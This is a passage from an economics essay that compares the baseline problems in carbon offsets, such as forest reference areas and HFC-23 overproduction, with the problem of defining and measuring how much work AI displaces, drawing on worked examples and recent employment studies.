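Economists call this adverse selection. In *The Economics of Carbon Offsets*, James Bushnell distinguishes it from moral hazard, which here means that a seller changes its behaviour to get a better baseline. He complains that regulators lump such problems together as "additionality". The two problems need different remedies. An auditor who visited all 50 sellers in the example would find accurate meters and no misconduct.

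Small errors do much less damage. A project with a low baseline still joins if the error costs it less than its profit of 20, the value of two credits. With errors of one tonne either way, all 100 projects join, half claim 11 tonnes and half claim 9, and the total is right. *Superadditionality* uses that term for the tonnes that sellers with strict baselines cut without credit, and reports simulations in which these tonnes equal or exceed the false credits. Selection is therefore worst where the likely error is large compared with the project's effect, as in forests, where a project may change the rate of clearing by only a fraction of a per cent a year.

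A regulator who cannot tell which baselines are wrong can still adjust all of them or require projects to enrol in groups. The table applies these remedies to the example.

| Baselines | Projects that join | Credits issued | Tonnes really cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half 20 too high, half 20 too low | 50 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Same errors, every baseline then lowered by 20 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
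| Same errors, every baseline then raised by 20 | 100 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Same errors, projects join in random pairs | about 75 | about 1,250 | about 750 |

Lowering every baseline eliminates the false credits, but half the cheap reductions still don't happen. Raising every baseline gets everyone to enrol but doubles the credits, to three for every real tonne. Ayers and colleagues find that limiting the distortion also conflicts with broadening enrolment in forest protocols.

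Grouping projects works better because high and low errors in the same group cancel. If all 100 projects had to join as one unit, the total would be exact. Salzman and Weisbach, in *The Additionality Double Standard*, cite a 2013 study by Arthur van Benthem and Suzi Kerr which found that broad baselines make offsets more efficient. The new province-wide forest baselines apply this idea, but Swinfield and colleagues warn that the prospect of joining might prompt a burst of clearing, which would raise the historical average.

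Discounting the credits is a poor remedy because it can make doing nothing more profitable than cutting emissions. American regulators may require a developer who fills 10 acres of wetland to buy credits for 20 or 30. Suppose the offset scheme likewise issued one credit for every three tonnes claimed. A seller with a high baseline could cut 10 tonnes, claim 30 and make a profit of 20. If it cut nothing, it could still claim the 20 tonnes of error in its baseline and make a profit of 67. All 50 sellers would therefore cut nothing, and the scheme would issue about 333 credits for no reduction in emissions.

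### Discretion over reference areas and models

In the selection example, errors arise by chance and sellers only respond to them. Forest developers, however, could choose among methods with different errors. Suppose four approved methods predict losses of 80, 90, 110 and 120 hectares when the correct figure is 100. The methods are right on average, but a developer who may pick any of them will claim 120.

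Swinfield and colleagues found that, in the 17 projects with mapped reference areas, the reference areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest when the comparison began. In 14 of the 17, the reference area included places more accessible than anywhere inside the project. One project in Peru used land just outside its boundary as its reference area. That land was on average 13.8 hours' travel from healthcare and 78 per cent forest, compared with 25.5 hours and 95 per cent for the project.

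The team then started from the independent estimate of forest saved and swapped in the developers' choices one at a time. Using the developers' reference areas raised the median saving from 0.20 to 0.64 per cent of the forest a year, about 57 per cent of the excess. Using the developers' own maps, which showed less clearing, lowered it to 0.35. The team attributed the remaining gap up to the certified 0.95, about 78 per cent of the excess, to the forecasting models. (The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the maps reduced the estimate.) The figure for the models is rough because it is a remainder and rests on inferred clearing rates in the reference areas. The rules let developers choose both the reference areas and the forecasting models.

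Some rules also assume that owners would do whatever they are legally allowed to do. The Massachusetts Audubon Society, a wildlife charity, sold credits for 9,700 acres that it would almost certainly have conserved anyway. According to Salzman and Weisbach, California's regulator certified the credits because the charity could legally have logged the land.

### Auditors whom the seller pays

Neither buyer nor seller gains from checking whether a credit is real, as Salzman and Weisbach also point out. Sellers typically hire the consultants who write the additionality study, and in the CDM they also choose and pay the auditor. Buyers want a certificate at a low price, and a seller who has changed nothing can charge the least. In the example above, a real tonne costs 8 to produce and a false one costs nothing. If the credit price fell to 7, the sellers with high baselines would stop cutting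 emissions and still sell 20 credits each.

The auditors had a motive for leniency, but it is much less certain how much of the over-crediting they caused. Auditors check a project against the approved method, so even one with no conflict of interest would have had to pass a reference area that the method allowed. If the registry appointed auditors and paid them from a common fee, that would remove the conflict of interest but not change the rules they apply. More checking also costs money. One estimate, made about ten years before Salzman and Weisbach wrote, put the full transaction costs of forest projects, including insurance, monitoring and certification, at 30 to 270 per cent of project income.

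### Factories that made waste gas in order to destroy it

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics, also produce the waste gas HFC-23. The CDM counted a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned one tonne earned 11,700 credits. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request from Carbon Market Watch, then called CDM Watch, put the running cost of burning the gas at about 8 US cents per credit. At 10 dollars a credit, a factory received 117,000 dollars for each tonne it burned, at a running cost of less than 1,000 dollars. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) put the cost of installing an incinerator at around 13.6 million dollars, which a factory could recover by burning about 120 tonnes of the gas.

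A factory could earn more by making more HCFC-22, or by running the process so that it produced a higher proportion of waste HFC-23. The waste rate, meaning tonnes of HFC-23 per 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, is typically between 1.4 and 4 per cent and depends partly on operating conditions. The CDM's board saw the danger early and ordered a review in September 2004 (UNFCCC, 2005).

The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* describes two caps in the resulting method. A factory could claim credits on no more HCFC-22 than it had made in its highest-output year between 2000 and 2004. The credited waste rate could not exceed 3 per cent or the factory's lowest yearly rate in that period, whichever was lower. The caps removed any gain from exceeding them, but a factory that could have run below them would still have lost money by doing so.

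The evidence of manipulation came from the factories' own reports. Carbon Market Watch reviewed 163 monitoring reports on which the CDM had issued credits. Eleven factories produced waste at or just above the credited rate, although rates at most of them had varied much more before the credits. Another began below its credited rate but exceeded it in every later report. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its yearly quota, then cut output and shut down in April 2008. It restarted on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year.

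Two factories, one in China and one in Mexico, used up their quotas so early that they could earn no credits for a whole reporting period. Both had markedly lower waste rates in those periods. The Chinese factory's rate averaged 1.1 per cent over five months of normal output, compared with a lowest yearly rate of 1.64 per cent before the project. If 1.1 per cent is what it would have achieved without the CDM, about a third of its credits were false. These periods come close to a comparison of the same factory with and without the payment, although only two factories provided such a test.

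Lambert Schneider also found, in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (*Climate Policy*, 2011), that factories made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. The CDM Methodologies Panel counted twelve factories that stopped production on reaching the cap. It noted that the waste rate also varies with a plant's load and the age of its catalyst. But it added that waste uses up fluorine, which gives factories a commercial reason to keep the rate low and makes it harder to find an innocent explanation for running steadily at the credited maximum. By June 2010, HFC-23 projects had produced 52 per cent of all CDM credits.

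Munnings and colleagues accept that the rules created bad incentives but dispute the net effect. They studied 12 projects in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013 and counted the gas that factories burned without credit because of the caps. They estimate that these uncredited reductions nearly equalled the false credits, so the projects had little effect on total emissions. The result depends on their scenarios for how much gas the factories would have released without the CDM. If it is right, strict caps on volume made up for manipulation of the waste rate.

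Without such caps the damage was larger. Russia's factories sold credits through Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for industrialised countries, in which the host government could approve projects and issue credits itself. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, reports a study by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss of four Russian plants that had received 54 million credits. Safeguards had been dropped at three of them and had never applied at the fourth. One plant's SF6 generation rate rose from a historical 2 per cent to 16.9 per cent once it could claim credits. If 2 per cent was still normal, up to seven-eighths of the credits earned at the higher rate were for gas that the plant would not otherwise have made. The plant burned the extra gas, so the harm came from the buyers, who emitted more in return for the credits.

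The seemingly simple remedy was to credit waste only up to the rate of a very well-run plant. Carbon Market Watch asked for a limit of 0.2 per cent, which would still have covered the running costs at a credit price of 1 dollar. In 2011 the panel proposed 1 or 1.4 per cent, but CDM Watch (2011) thought that even 1 per cent would leave factories with a reason to overproduce.

Raphael Calel, later the lead author of the Indian wind farm study, argued in *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment* (2011) that a more accurate baseline would not be enough. In his model, an owner decides whether to build a factory, and then the board decides whether to issue credits. Suppose the factory would emit 100 tonnes without an incinerator and 10 with one, and would be worth building only if it earned credits. Otherwise, the owner would choose an investment that emits 5. The board would prefer that the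 owner not build the factory. Once it is running, though, the board must choose between 100 tonnes and 10, so it issues the credits. The owner foresees this and builds, even though the board knows the true baseline. Calel concludes that the board must find a way to commit itself to refusing credits, or else a fund should pay for such reductions directly.

The argument assumes that the board counts only the factory's own emissions. If the board also counts the 90 tonnes that buyers emit with the credits, the total is 100 tonnes whether it issues them or not, and it has little reason to give in. The board did later tighten the HFC-23 rules, which suggests that it was less helpless than the model implies.

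### Leakage outside the boundary

The HFC-23 method counted leakage only from transporting sludge and left out the effect on other factories. The CDM Methodologies Panel thought that plants in the scheme might produce up to their quotas and take sales from newer plants outside it, which probably had lower waste rates. Carbon Market Watch (2010) pointed out that the method would then overstate the reductions, since the displaced plants would have made less HFC-23 for the same quantity of refrigerant.

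Developers have little reason to look for leakage, because every tonne they find reduces their credits. Leakage also misleads the researchers who check forest credits afterwards. If clearing moves from a project into the forest they use as a control, the control loses more trees than it otherwise would, and the project looks more effective than it was. Swinfield and colleagues report that some evaluators use only controls beyond a certain distance from the project, but warn that this may not be enough.

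### Whether any baseline could be right

Larry Lohmann, of the British research and campaign group The Corner House, thinks the search for better baselines is a mistake. The argument in Lohmann (2016), in *The Problem is not 'Bad Baselines' but the Concept of Counterfactual Baselines*, has these steps:

1. Every offset scheme needs criteria that separate additional projects from non-additional ones.
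2. No such criteria can exist.
3. It is therefore as meaningless to call a project non-additional as to call it additional.
4. Nobody can verify that any single project helps or harms the climate.
5. Offsets as a whole must therefore be making climate change worse.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which has two readings. On the weaker reading, there is a fact about what would have happened, but nobody can observe it. This already follows from Holland's problem of causal inference, and it does not make the word "non-additional" meaningless. On the stronger reading, there is no such fact. That is somewhat plausible for a forest, whose fate over thirty years depends on elections, prices and choices that nobody has made. It is hardly plausible for Gillenwater's abandoned coal mine, where nobody would flare the methane without being paid. Step 2 may hold for some projects, but not for all.

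Step 5 also does not follow from step 4. If nobody can tell whether any project helps or harms, the total effect is unknown too. Saying that offsets make things worse means that real reductions fall short of credits. That is a claim about what would have happened without the offsets, and Lohmann has just ruled out such claims.

The main reply to Lohmann is that researchers can estimate what would have happened on average without knowing what would have happened in any single case. In the Indian cookstove trial, households received new stoves at random, so the households without one showed how much wood the others would have burned on average. Forest projects were not assigned at random, so researchers build a control group from similar land. Other researchers have tested these methods on simulated landscapes, where they set the true rate of clearing themselves, and Swinfield and colleagues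 report that the methods proved reliable.

That answers Lohmann's objection about programmes, provided that paying one unit does not change what happens to the others. Rana, Fleischman and Sharma, as described by the website REDD-Monitor, argue that landscapes often break this and similar conditions because their parts affect each other through feedback, delays and thresholds. A simulation without those features cannot settle the matter. The reply also does not help most buyers, who already hold certificates for particular tonnes from a particular project, issued against a forecast. Swinfield and colleagues suggest that buyers spread their purchases over many projects. Buyers who do so rely on the average and can reasonably ignore Lohmann's point about single projects.

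### Why a false credit does more harm than a wasted subsidy

Salzman and Weisbach, two American law professors, accept that additionality is hard to prove but ask why only offsets require proof of it. Since 1986 a federal tax credit has helped pay for about 3 million homes for low-income tenants. Developers would have built some of them anyway, and no developer has to show otherwise. A clean-electricity credit expected to cost 51 billion dollars over ten years has no additionality test either. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax credit only for investment above a firm's past average, and policymakers judged even that too complicated. Tax lawyers call paying for what would have happened anyway "buying the base". Salzman and Weisbach think offsets have the same problem, and that it looks worse in offsets mainly because people see the buyer as a polluter breaking a promise.

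This leaves out the fact that an offset lets its buyer emit more. In the earlier example, a government that paid 10 for each of the 1,500 claimed tonnes would spend 15,000 to cut emissions by 500 tonnes, or 30 a tonne. That is poor value, but emissions would still fall. If the sellers sold the same claims as offsets, the buyers would emit an extra 1,500 tonnes, and total emissions would rise by 1,000. Likewise, a needless housing credit means fewer new homes than the money could have bought, but it doesn't permit anyone to demolish a home. In Salzman and Weisbach's own illustration, five false credits raise the emissions allowed under a 100-tonne cap to 105 tonnes.

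They also describe a remedy that would narrow the gap. If a third of subsidised homes would have been built anyway, a government that wants 100 extra homes can subsidise 150. Similarly, a climate regulator could lower the cap to allow for the false credits it expects. But it would need to know their share in advance, and estimates for forest projects vary several-fold. The remedy also wouldn't work for credits used to meet a company's net-zero pledge, because there is no cap to lower.

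The harm from a false credit used for a voluntary pledge also depends on what the buyer would have done without it. A false credit adds a tonne to the atmosphere only if the buyer would otherwise have cut that tonne. A power station under a legal cap would have had to cut it or buy an allowance from somebody else. An airline with a voluntary pledge might have flown the same routes anyway, in which case the credit misleads its passengers without raising emissions.

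Salzman and Weisbach still want regulators to test for additionality, because nearly every forest and farm could claim to be storing carbon, and a scheme with no test would fill up with false credits. They recommend proxies that are easy to observe and hard to influence, such as limiting forest credits to regions where deforestation is a serious risk. They also note that some buyers now describe their payments as contributions to the climate rather than as cancelling their own emissions. This removes the extra harm from false credits, because these buyers lose money but do not use the credits to justify emitting.

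### Which causes administration could cure

Better administration could deal with the errors that come from letting an interested party choose. Registries can take the choice of reference areas and forecasting models away from developers, as the new forest rules partly do, and appoint the auditors themselves. They can base a factory's assumed waste rate on best practice instead of its own history. An international body can supervise governments that issue credits, which would have closed the Russian loophole. If the breakdown of the excess forest credits is even roughly right, such changes would have prevented most of them.

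Selection is harder to remove, because it can occur whenever membership is voluntary and sellers can judge the baseline before joining. Setting the baseline afterwards, from control groups, helps because sellers must commit before they know the error. But the scheme must then charge for shortfalls. In the example, if the scheme pays for high baselines and ignores low ones, a seller who doesn't know which error it will get can expect to earn 100 by enrolling and doing nothing. Cutting 10 tonnes would reduce its expected profit to 70. If the scheme subtracts shortfalls, doing nothing earns zero on average and cutting earns 20, so all 100 projects cut and the total is correct. But few landowners would accept a contract under which they might owe money after doing everything they promised. Sellers would also still know things about their own land that control groups don't capture. A compulsory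 scheme, such as a tax, avoids this kind of selection, but participants would still be tempted to influence the baseline.

A wider boundary captures more of the leakage but not all of it, because trade in timber or refrigerants crosses every boundary that a certifier could realistically monitor.

Two causes of errors in the sellers' favour are built into any scheme that pays a participant for the difference between an assigned baseline and a measurement. First, the participant gains from a higher baseline, so the scheme is safe only to the extent that the baseline depends on things the participant cannot affect. Second, neither side can ever show that the baseline for a single project was right.

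## What it means for AI to replace a worker's task

Offset programmes disagree about baselines but agree on the unit they measure, a tonne of carbon dioxide. Work has no equally settled unit. A company that says AI has replaced some of its staff may mean that software now does tasks they used to do, that they work fewer hours, or that the company employs fewer people. Each of these can happen without the others, so anyone setting a baseline for lost work must first choose which to count.

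### The task model

Most economists who study automation start from tasks. In the model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed, producing something requires N tasks, of which people do N_L and machines do the rest. According to *AI and jobs*, a review of this research by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), the usual version lets a firm give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, but every task must still be done. Extra welding on a car, for example, can't make up for missing brakes.

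Suppose a support agent costs 24 dollars an hour and answers three customer questions, or tickets, in that time, so each ticket costs 8 dollars. An AI system costs 1 dollar a ticket to run, but some of its answers contain mistakes that cost 100 dollars each to fix. If one answer in ten contains a mistake, the average cost is 11 dollars a ticket and the firm should keep the agent. If one in twenty does, the average cost is 6 dollars and the firm should switch. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) includes the risk of errors in this comparison, along with the system's fixed cost. A fixed cost of 300,000 dollars adds 1.50 dollars a ticket at a desk with 200,000 suitable tickets and 15 dollars at a desk with 20,000. At the lower error rate, the large desk would switch and the small one would not, although the AI is equally capable at both.

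The effect on employment follows from the wage bill. Let W be the hourly wage, L the hours worked, Y the value of output and s the share of that value that goes to labour. Then W × L = s × Y, or

L = s × Y / W

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, summarise the model in similar notation, with s depending on N_L / N, the fraction of tasks that people do. When machines take over tasks from people, s falls (the displacement effect). Cheaper production raises Y (the productivity effect). New tasks for people, such as checking an AI system's answers, raise s again.

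If an industry has output worth 100, a wage of 1 and a labour share of 60 per cent, people work 60 hours. If automation cuts the labour share to 54 per cent and nothing else changes, hours fall to 54. If lower costs also raise output by 5 per cent, hours come to 56.7. If new tasks then bring the share back up to 57 per cent, hours come to 59.9. Without new tasks, output would have to grow by about 11 per cent to restore the 60 hours. That much growth is unlikely after what del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call "so-so automation", in which the machine is barely better than the worker. The firm still switches to save a little money, so the labour share falls just as far, but output hardly rises.

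In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) conclude that new tasks always raise the demand for labour. They attribute the slow employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

The displacement effect in this model is the fall in demand for labour before output grows or new tasks appear, whereas displaced hours, as defined earlier, are the reduction that remains after a firm has adjusted. The basic model assumes that people who lose one task move straight to other work, perhaps for lower pay, so it can't describe unemployment.

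### From exposure to net employment

Exposure measures whether AI could do an occupation's tasks, or whether people seem to use it for them. Exposure scores such as Gupta and Kumar's are easily mistaken for measures of job loss. For each task, they multiply its importance, an AI capability score, an estimate of how far an AI agent could complete it without handing over to a person, and an assumed rate of adoption. They label an occupation as at moderate risk of displacement if its total reaches 0.35, and project that 93.2 per cent of the 236 occupations they studied will reach that threshold in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. Credit analysts and judges are among those with scores between 0.43 and 0.47. But the calculation includes no record of anyone working fewer hours, and the law, more than the price of software, determines who may act as a judge.

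AI adoption can refer to firms or to their workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, to which about a tenth of the sampled businesses responded. It reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function such as marketing, while 23 per cent had workers who used it in their tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers directly, showing them the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asking which they regularly did and which of those they had used generative AI to help with. Someone who had a chatbot tidy one letter could give the same answer as someone who handed over all their letters.

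Most firms that use AI report that they do not use it to replace workers' tasks. In the Census survey, 66 per cent of firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks. Among firms that had replaced tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number.

Substitution doesn't always reduce the hours people work. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which took over most of what telephone operators did, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The economists spend the saved time on research. Universities don't employ fewer economists as a result, and might even want more.

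If people at a firm lose 16,000 hours of work a year, that equals ten full-time jobs of 1,600 hours each. The employer might dismiss ten people, wait for ten to leave and not replace them, or shorten everyone's week. A count of layoffs would include only the dismissals.

Job losses in some roles need not reduce total employment, because lower costs may help the firm grow and hire in other roles. Using data up to 2023, before most firms had generative AI, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that such growth largely offset the losses in exposed occupations. Some jobs with little exposure, such as food preparation, declined relative to other jobs because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

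### One support desk with five baselines

Suppose a company's support staff worked 160,000 hours last year and answered 480,000 tickets, or three an hour. This year the company installs an AI system. Customers send 600,000 tickets. The AI resolves 200,000, and the staff answer the other 400,000 in 100,000 hours, or four an hour. The company knows all these figures exactly from its records. The table subtracts this year's 100,000 hours from each of five possible baselines.

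| Assumption about the year without AI | Baseline hours | Displaced hours |
|---|---|---|
| The same hours as last year | 160,000 | 60,000 |
| The staff's 100,000 hours, plus the AI's tickets at three an hour | about 166,700 | about 66,700 |
| All 600,000 tickets, at three an hour | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 540,000 tickets, at three an hour | 180,000 | 80,000 |
| 400,000 tickets, at three an hour | about 133,300 | about 33,300 |

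The largest estimate is three times the smallest. Last year's hours are a weak baseline, as in any before-and-after comparison, because the workload might have changed even without AI.

Converting the AI's tickets to hours at the staff's old speed leaves out the staff's own improvement. At three tickets an hour, they would have needed 133,300 hours for the tickets they answered in 100,000. If the AI made them faster, for instance by drafting their replies, the 33,300 hours saved belong in the total, which brings it to 100,000. If better training made them faster, those hours don't count, and the staff would presumably have answered the AI's tickets at four an hour too, so the AI displaced only 50,000 hours.

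Companies often publish figures that resemble the old-speed calculation. CX Dive (2025) reports that the payments firm Klarna credits its AI agent with the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, although the firm had scaled back its plans to replace human agents. The figure measures the software's output in units of staff, which doesn't imply that Klarna would otherwise have employed 853 more people. The AI developer Anthropic did a similar calculation for 100,000 conversations with its Claude model. It used Claude to estimate that people would have needed an average of 1.4 hours per task, and valued that labour at 55 dollars. The estimate omits time that users spent checking the work outside the conversation.

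The 100,000-hour figure holds output fixed at this year's 600,000 tickets. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the labour needed for a fixed output from observed employment, which also reflects changes in scale, the supply of workers and the mix of tasks. At this desk, the average ticket took 20 minutes of staff time last year and takes 10 now. That drop is a good measure of how much less labour a ticket needs, but the 100,000 hours equal the hours people lost only if, without AI, the company would have received all 600,000 tickets and paid staff to answer them.

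The desk might have received fewer tickets without AI. Some customers may write in only because the AI replies at once, when they would otherwise have looked up the answer themselves. If there are 60,000 such tickets, the desk would have received 540,000 without AI. Staff would have needed 20,000 hours to answer the extra tickets, but nobody would have worked those hours because the tickets would not have existed. Displacement is therefore 80,000 hours rather than 100,000.

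The last row could describe a company that was losing customers until the AI offered them help at night. Without the AI, its staff would have worked only 133,300 hours, so 26,700 of the 60,000 hours lost since last year would have gone anyway. If the number of tickets would have fallen below 300,000 without the AI, displaced hours would be negative, because staff would now be working more than they would have without it.

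### Hard cases for the definition

In the third row of the table, staff would have worked 40,000 more hours than last year, equivalent to 25 full-time posts. The company never advertised those posts, so it has no record of them, but they count as displacement because people lost the chance to be hired. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in November 2025, would not cover them. It would require companies to report each quarter how many people they had laid off substantially because of AI and how many posts they had decided not to fill for the same reason, but an unfilled post would count only if someone had held it in the previous quarter. The omission could be large, since Gan cites a study of résumé data by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which junior employment at firms adopting AI fell mainly through slower hiring.

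A start-up that has used AI since its first day has no payroll from before it used AI to serve as a baseline. If its software answers 50,000 tickets a year, staff working at three an hour would have needed about 16,700 hours. Without AI, the founders might have hired those staff, or they might never have started the company. In the second case, the start-up displaced nobody from its own payroll, although it may have taken customers from firms that employ people. An industry-wide estimate of support work could include those losses, but the start-up's own report could not. The Senate bill would at first apply only to listed companies and federal agencies, and would let regulators decide which other firms to include.

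The earlier call-centre case, in which an insurer's software took hours from a contractor's staff, can also happen in reverse. Suppose an insurer closes its support desk and hires a contractor whose AI answers nearly everything. Each firm could accurately report that its own AI had displaced none of its staff, because the insurer cut jobs without using AI and the contractor used AI without cutting jobs. The Senate bill doesn't specify whose AI must have automated the work, so the insurer might have to report its layoffs if it knew how the contractor operated. A definition that tracks the task across both firms would count these hours once.

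AI also does work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and this is not substitution. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated on average that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Examples included interactive data displays and exploratory projects that were not worth doing by hand. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points, so the average is rough, and each answer was a guess about a counterfactual. Still, treating the 55 dollars per task as lost wages would count this kind of work too.

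AI sometimes replaces older software, so the right comparison is with the software the desk would otherwise have had. Suppose a simple menu-based program would have resolved 50,000 of the AI's 200,000 tickets. People would then have answered only the other 150,000, and at the old speed the AI displaced 50,000 hours of work instead of 66,700. The figure also depends on the legal definition of AI, which the Senate bill borrows from a 2020 law. If that definition also covers the older program, a year "without AI" has neither program, and the figure returns to 66,700.

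Many jobs contain tasks that AI does only in part. If AI drafts replies to tickets and staff check and send them, a count of tickets shows no substitution, because a person still dealt with each one. Yet staff time per ticket has fallen from 20 minutes to 15. Someone who counted drafting and checking as separate tasks would conclude that AI had taken over half of them. Hours worked, unlike the number of tasks replaced, do not depend on how finely the observer divides the work.

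Gan similarly divides work into execution, which produces a first version, and evaluation, which judges whether it is good enough. In Gan's example, people still do half of the evaluation work. If AI then cuts human execution work by 10 per cent, total human labour falls by 7.5 per cent in an occupation where execution is 60 per cent of the tasks, and by 5.7 per cent where it is 40 per cent.

In the model of Hampole and colleagues, higher average exposure to AI reduces demand for an occupation, but the loss is smaller when the same exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. If AI does one of a worker's five tasks completely, the worker can put the time into the other four. But if it does a fifth of every task, the worker has no untouched task to move to, and the firm is more likely to cut staff.

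A change in quality can make it unclear whether the AI is doing the same task. Suppose 60,000 of this year's tickets came from customers who wrote again because the AI's first answer was useless. Without AI there would have been 540,000 tickets and the AI displaced 80,000 hours, the same as if its quick replies had attracted 60,000 extra questions. The company could count only tickets that stay closed for a month, but that would still include tickets from customers who gave up, and it would ignore improvements such as answers at three in the morning.

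### Which definitions can be measured

Some of these quantities can come straight from records, while others need an estimate of what would have happened.

| Quantity | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by AI | System logs and a rule for what counts as completed | Whether a person would have done them, and help with tasks that people finished |
| Labour saved on this year's output | This year's hours and volume, and the earlier speed | Changes in demand, and other reasons why people work faster |
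| Layoffs that employers attribute to AI | Employers' statements | Posts never created, shorter hours and natural turnover |
| Paid hours lost at a firm | An estimate of the year without AI | Other firms' gains and losses |
| Net change in employment due to AI | An estimate for the whole economy without AI | Which people and firms lost the work |

Completed tasks and labour saved are precise enough to measure if the company defines in advance what counts as a ticket and as a resolved one. An agency can count layoffs attributed to AI just as exactly, but the count relies on employers' reports, which may be wrong about the cause.

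The hours lost at a firm are the closest match to displacement. This definition becomes precise once it specifies which AI system to remove, which older software would remain and what standard of service to assume, and includes contractors' work. Even then, the support desk's records are consistent with a loss of anywhere from 33,300 to 100,000 hours, because no record shows how many tickets would have arrived without the AI. The definition also leaves out the start-up that never hired anyone, whose effect would appear only in an industry-wide estimate.

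## What studies of AI and employment can and cannot identify

No one can observe how many people an industry would have hired without AI, so most recent studies estimate AI's effect by comparing exposed occupations with ones that AI could hardly affect. They have found no sign of large job losses across the whole economy. Several have found that employment of workers in their early twenties has declined in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, but none has cleanly separated the effect of AI from other changes at about the same time.

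### Other occupations as the baseline

Researchers first score each occupation's exposure to AI. The most widely used scores come from Eloundou and co-authors, who rated the tasks in O*NET, a database of what American occupations involve. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Researchers average the task scores for each occupation, then sort occupations into groups, often five, from least to most exposed.

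They next choose a starting date, usually November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and measure how employment in each group has changed since. To attribute the result to AI, they must also assume that without AI, employment in the exposed groups would have grown as fast as in the others. Economists call this assumption parallel trends.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applied the method to payroll records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Out of every 1,000 young workers in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed groups. By June 2026 there were about 507, which is 120 (19 per cent) fewer than the 627 there would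 have been if employment in those groups had grown as fast as in the other three.

The 627 is a baseline in the same sense as the forecast loss in a forest project. It is better than most forest baselines because it uses what happened in the comparison group instead of a forecast, and because nobody earns more if the gap is larger. But the groups are poorly matched. Massenkoff and McCrory, in a March 2026 report for Anthropic, found that workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 per cent more than workers with no exposure, and that 17.4 per cent of the most exposed had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 per cent of the unexposed. An evaluator who found differences that large between a protected forest and its control would look for another control.

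Movement between the groups also distorts the gap. If 20 of the 120 missing workers had taken less exposed jobs instead, they would have raised growth in the comparison group from about 5 per cent to 10. Excluding them would lower the baseline to about 600 and the shortfall to 15.5 per cent. Leakage into control forests biases evaluations of offset projects in the same way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups, but that finding does not cover graduates who took a first job in a shop because no software firm was hiring.

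### What the newest estimates found

In the same payroll records, employment across all ages rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations kept pace with that of their peers elsewhere. The shortfall among young workers was 15 per cent in July 2025 and has widened since. It came from reduced hiring, since employers parted with existing staff less often than before in both exposed and unexposed jobs.

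Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Earlier versions of the study led with an estimate that removed shocks common to everyone at a firm. That estimate proved sensitive to improvements in the team's data processing, and the new version leads with the simple comparison, which involves fewer modelling choices.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, who are larger than the average employer. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial firms (23.1 and 21.3 points). They disagreed most in education, health and public administration,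 where exposed young workers did much better than unexposed ones in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the disagreement, but some of the missing jobs may have moved to employers outside the ADP sample.

Government records offer a partial check. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used data that match employees to employers and compared industries within states instead of occupations. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12.4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of industries and held steady in less exposed ones. Here too the cause was a drop in hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it was calculated against a smaller workforce.

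The Anthropic report found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers. It also found that young people's monthly rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, a result that barely reached statistical significance. These findings are compatible because someone who has never had a job often has no occupation recorded in the survey and may go back to school instead of looking for work.

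Unemployment is also a poor gauge of slow losses. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method could detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate, enough to reveal a white-collar recession in which the rate doubled from 3 to 6 per cent. But people leave unemployment quickly. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) assumes that 45 per cent do so each month, by finding work or giving up the search. On its assumptions, fewer than 3 of every 100 jobs lost since late 2022 would show up as unemployment in an average month.

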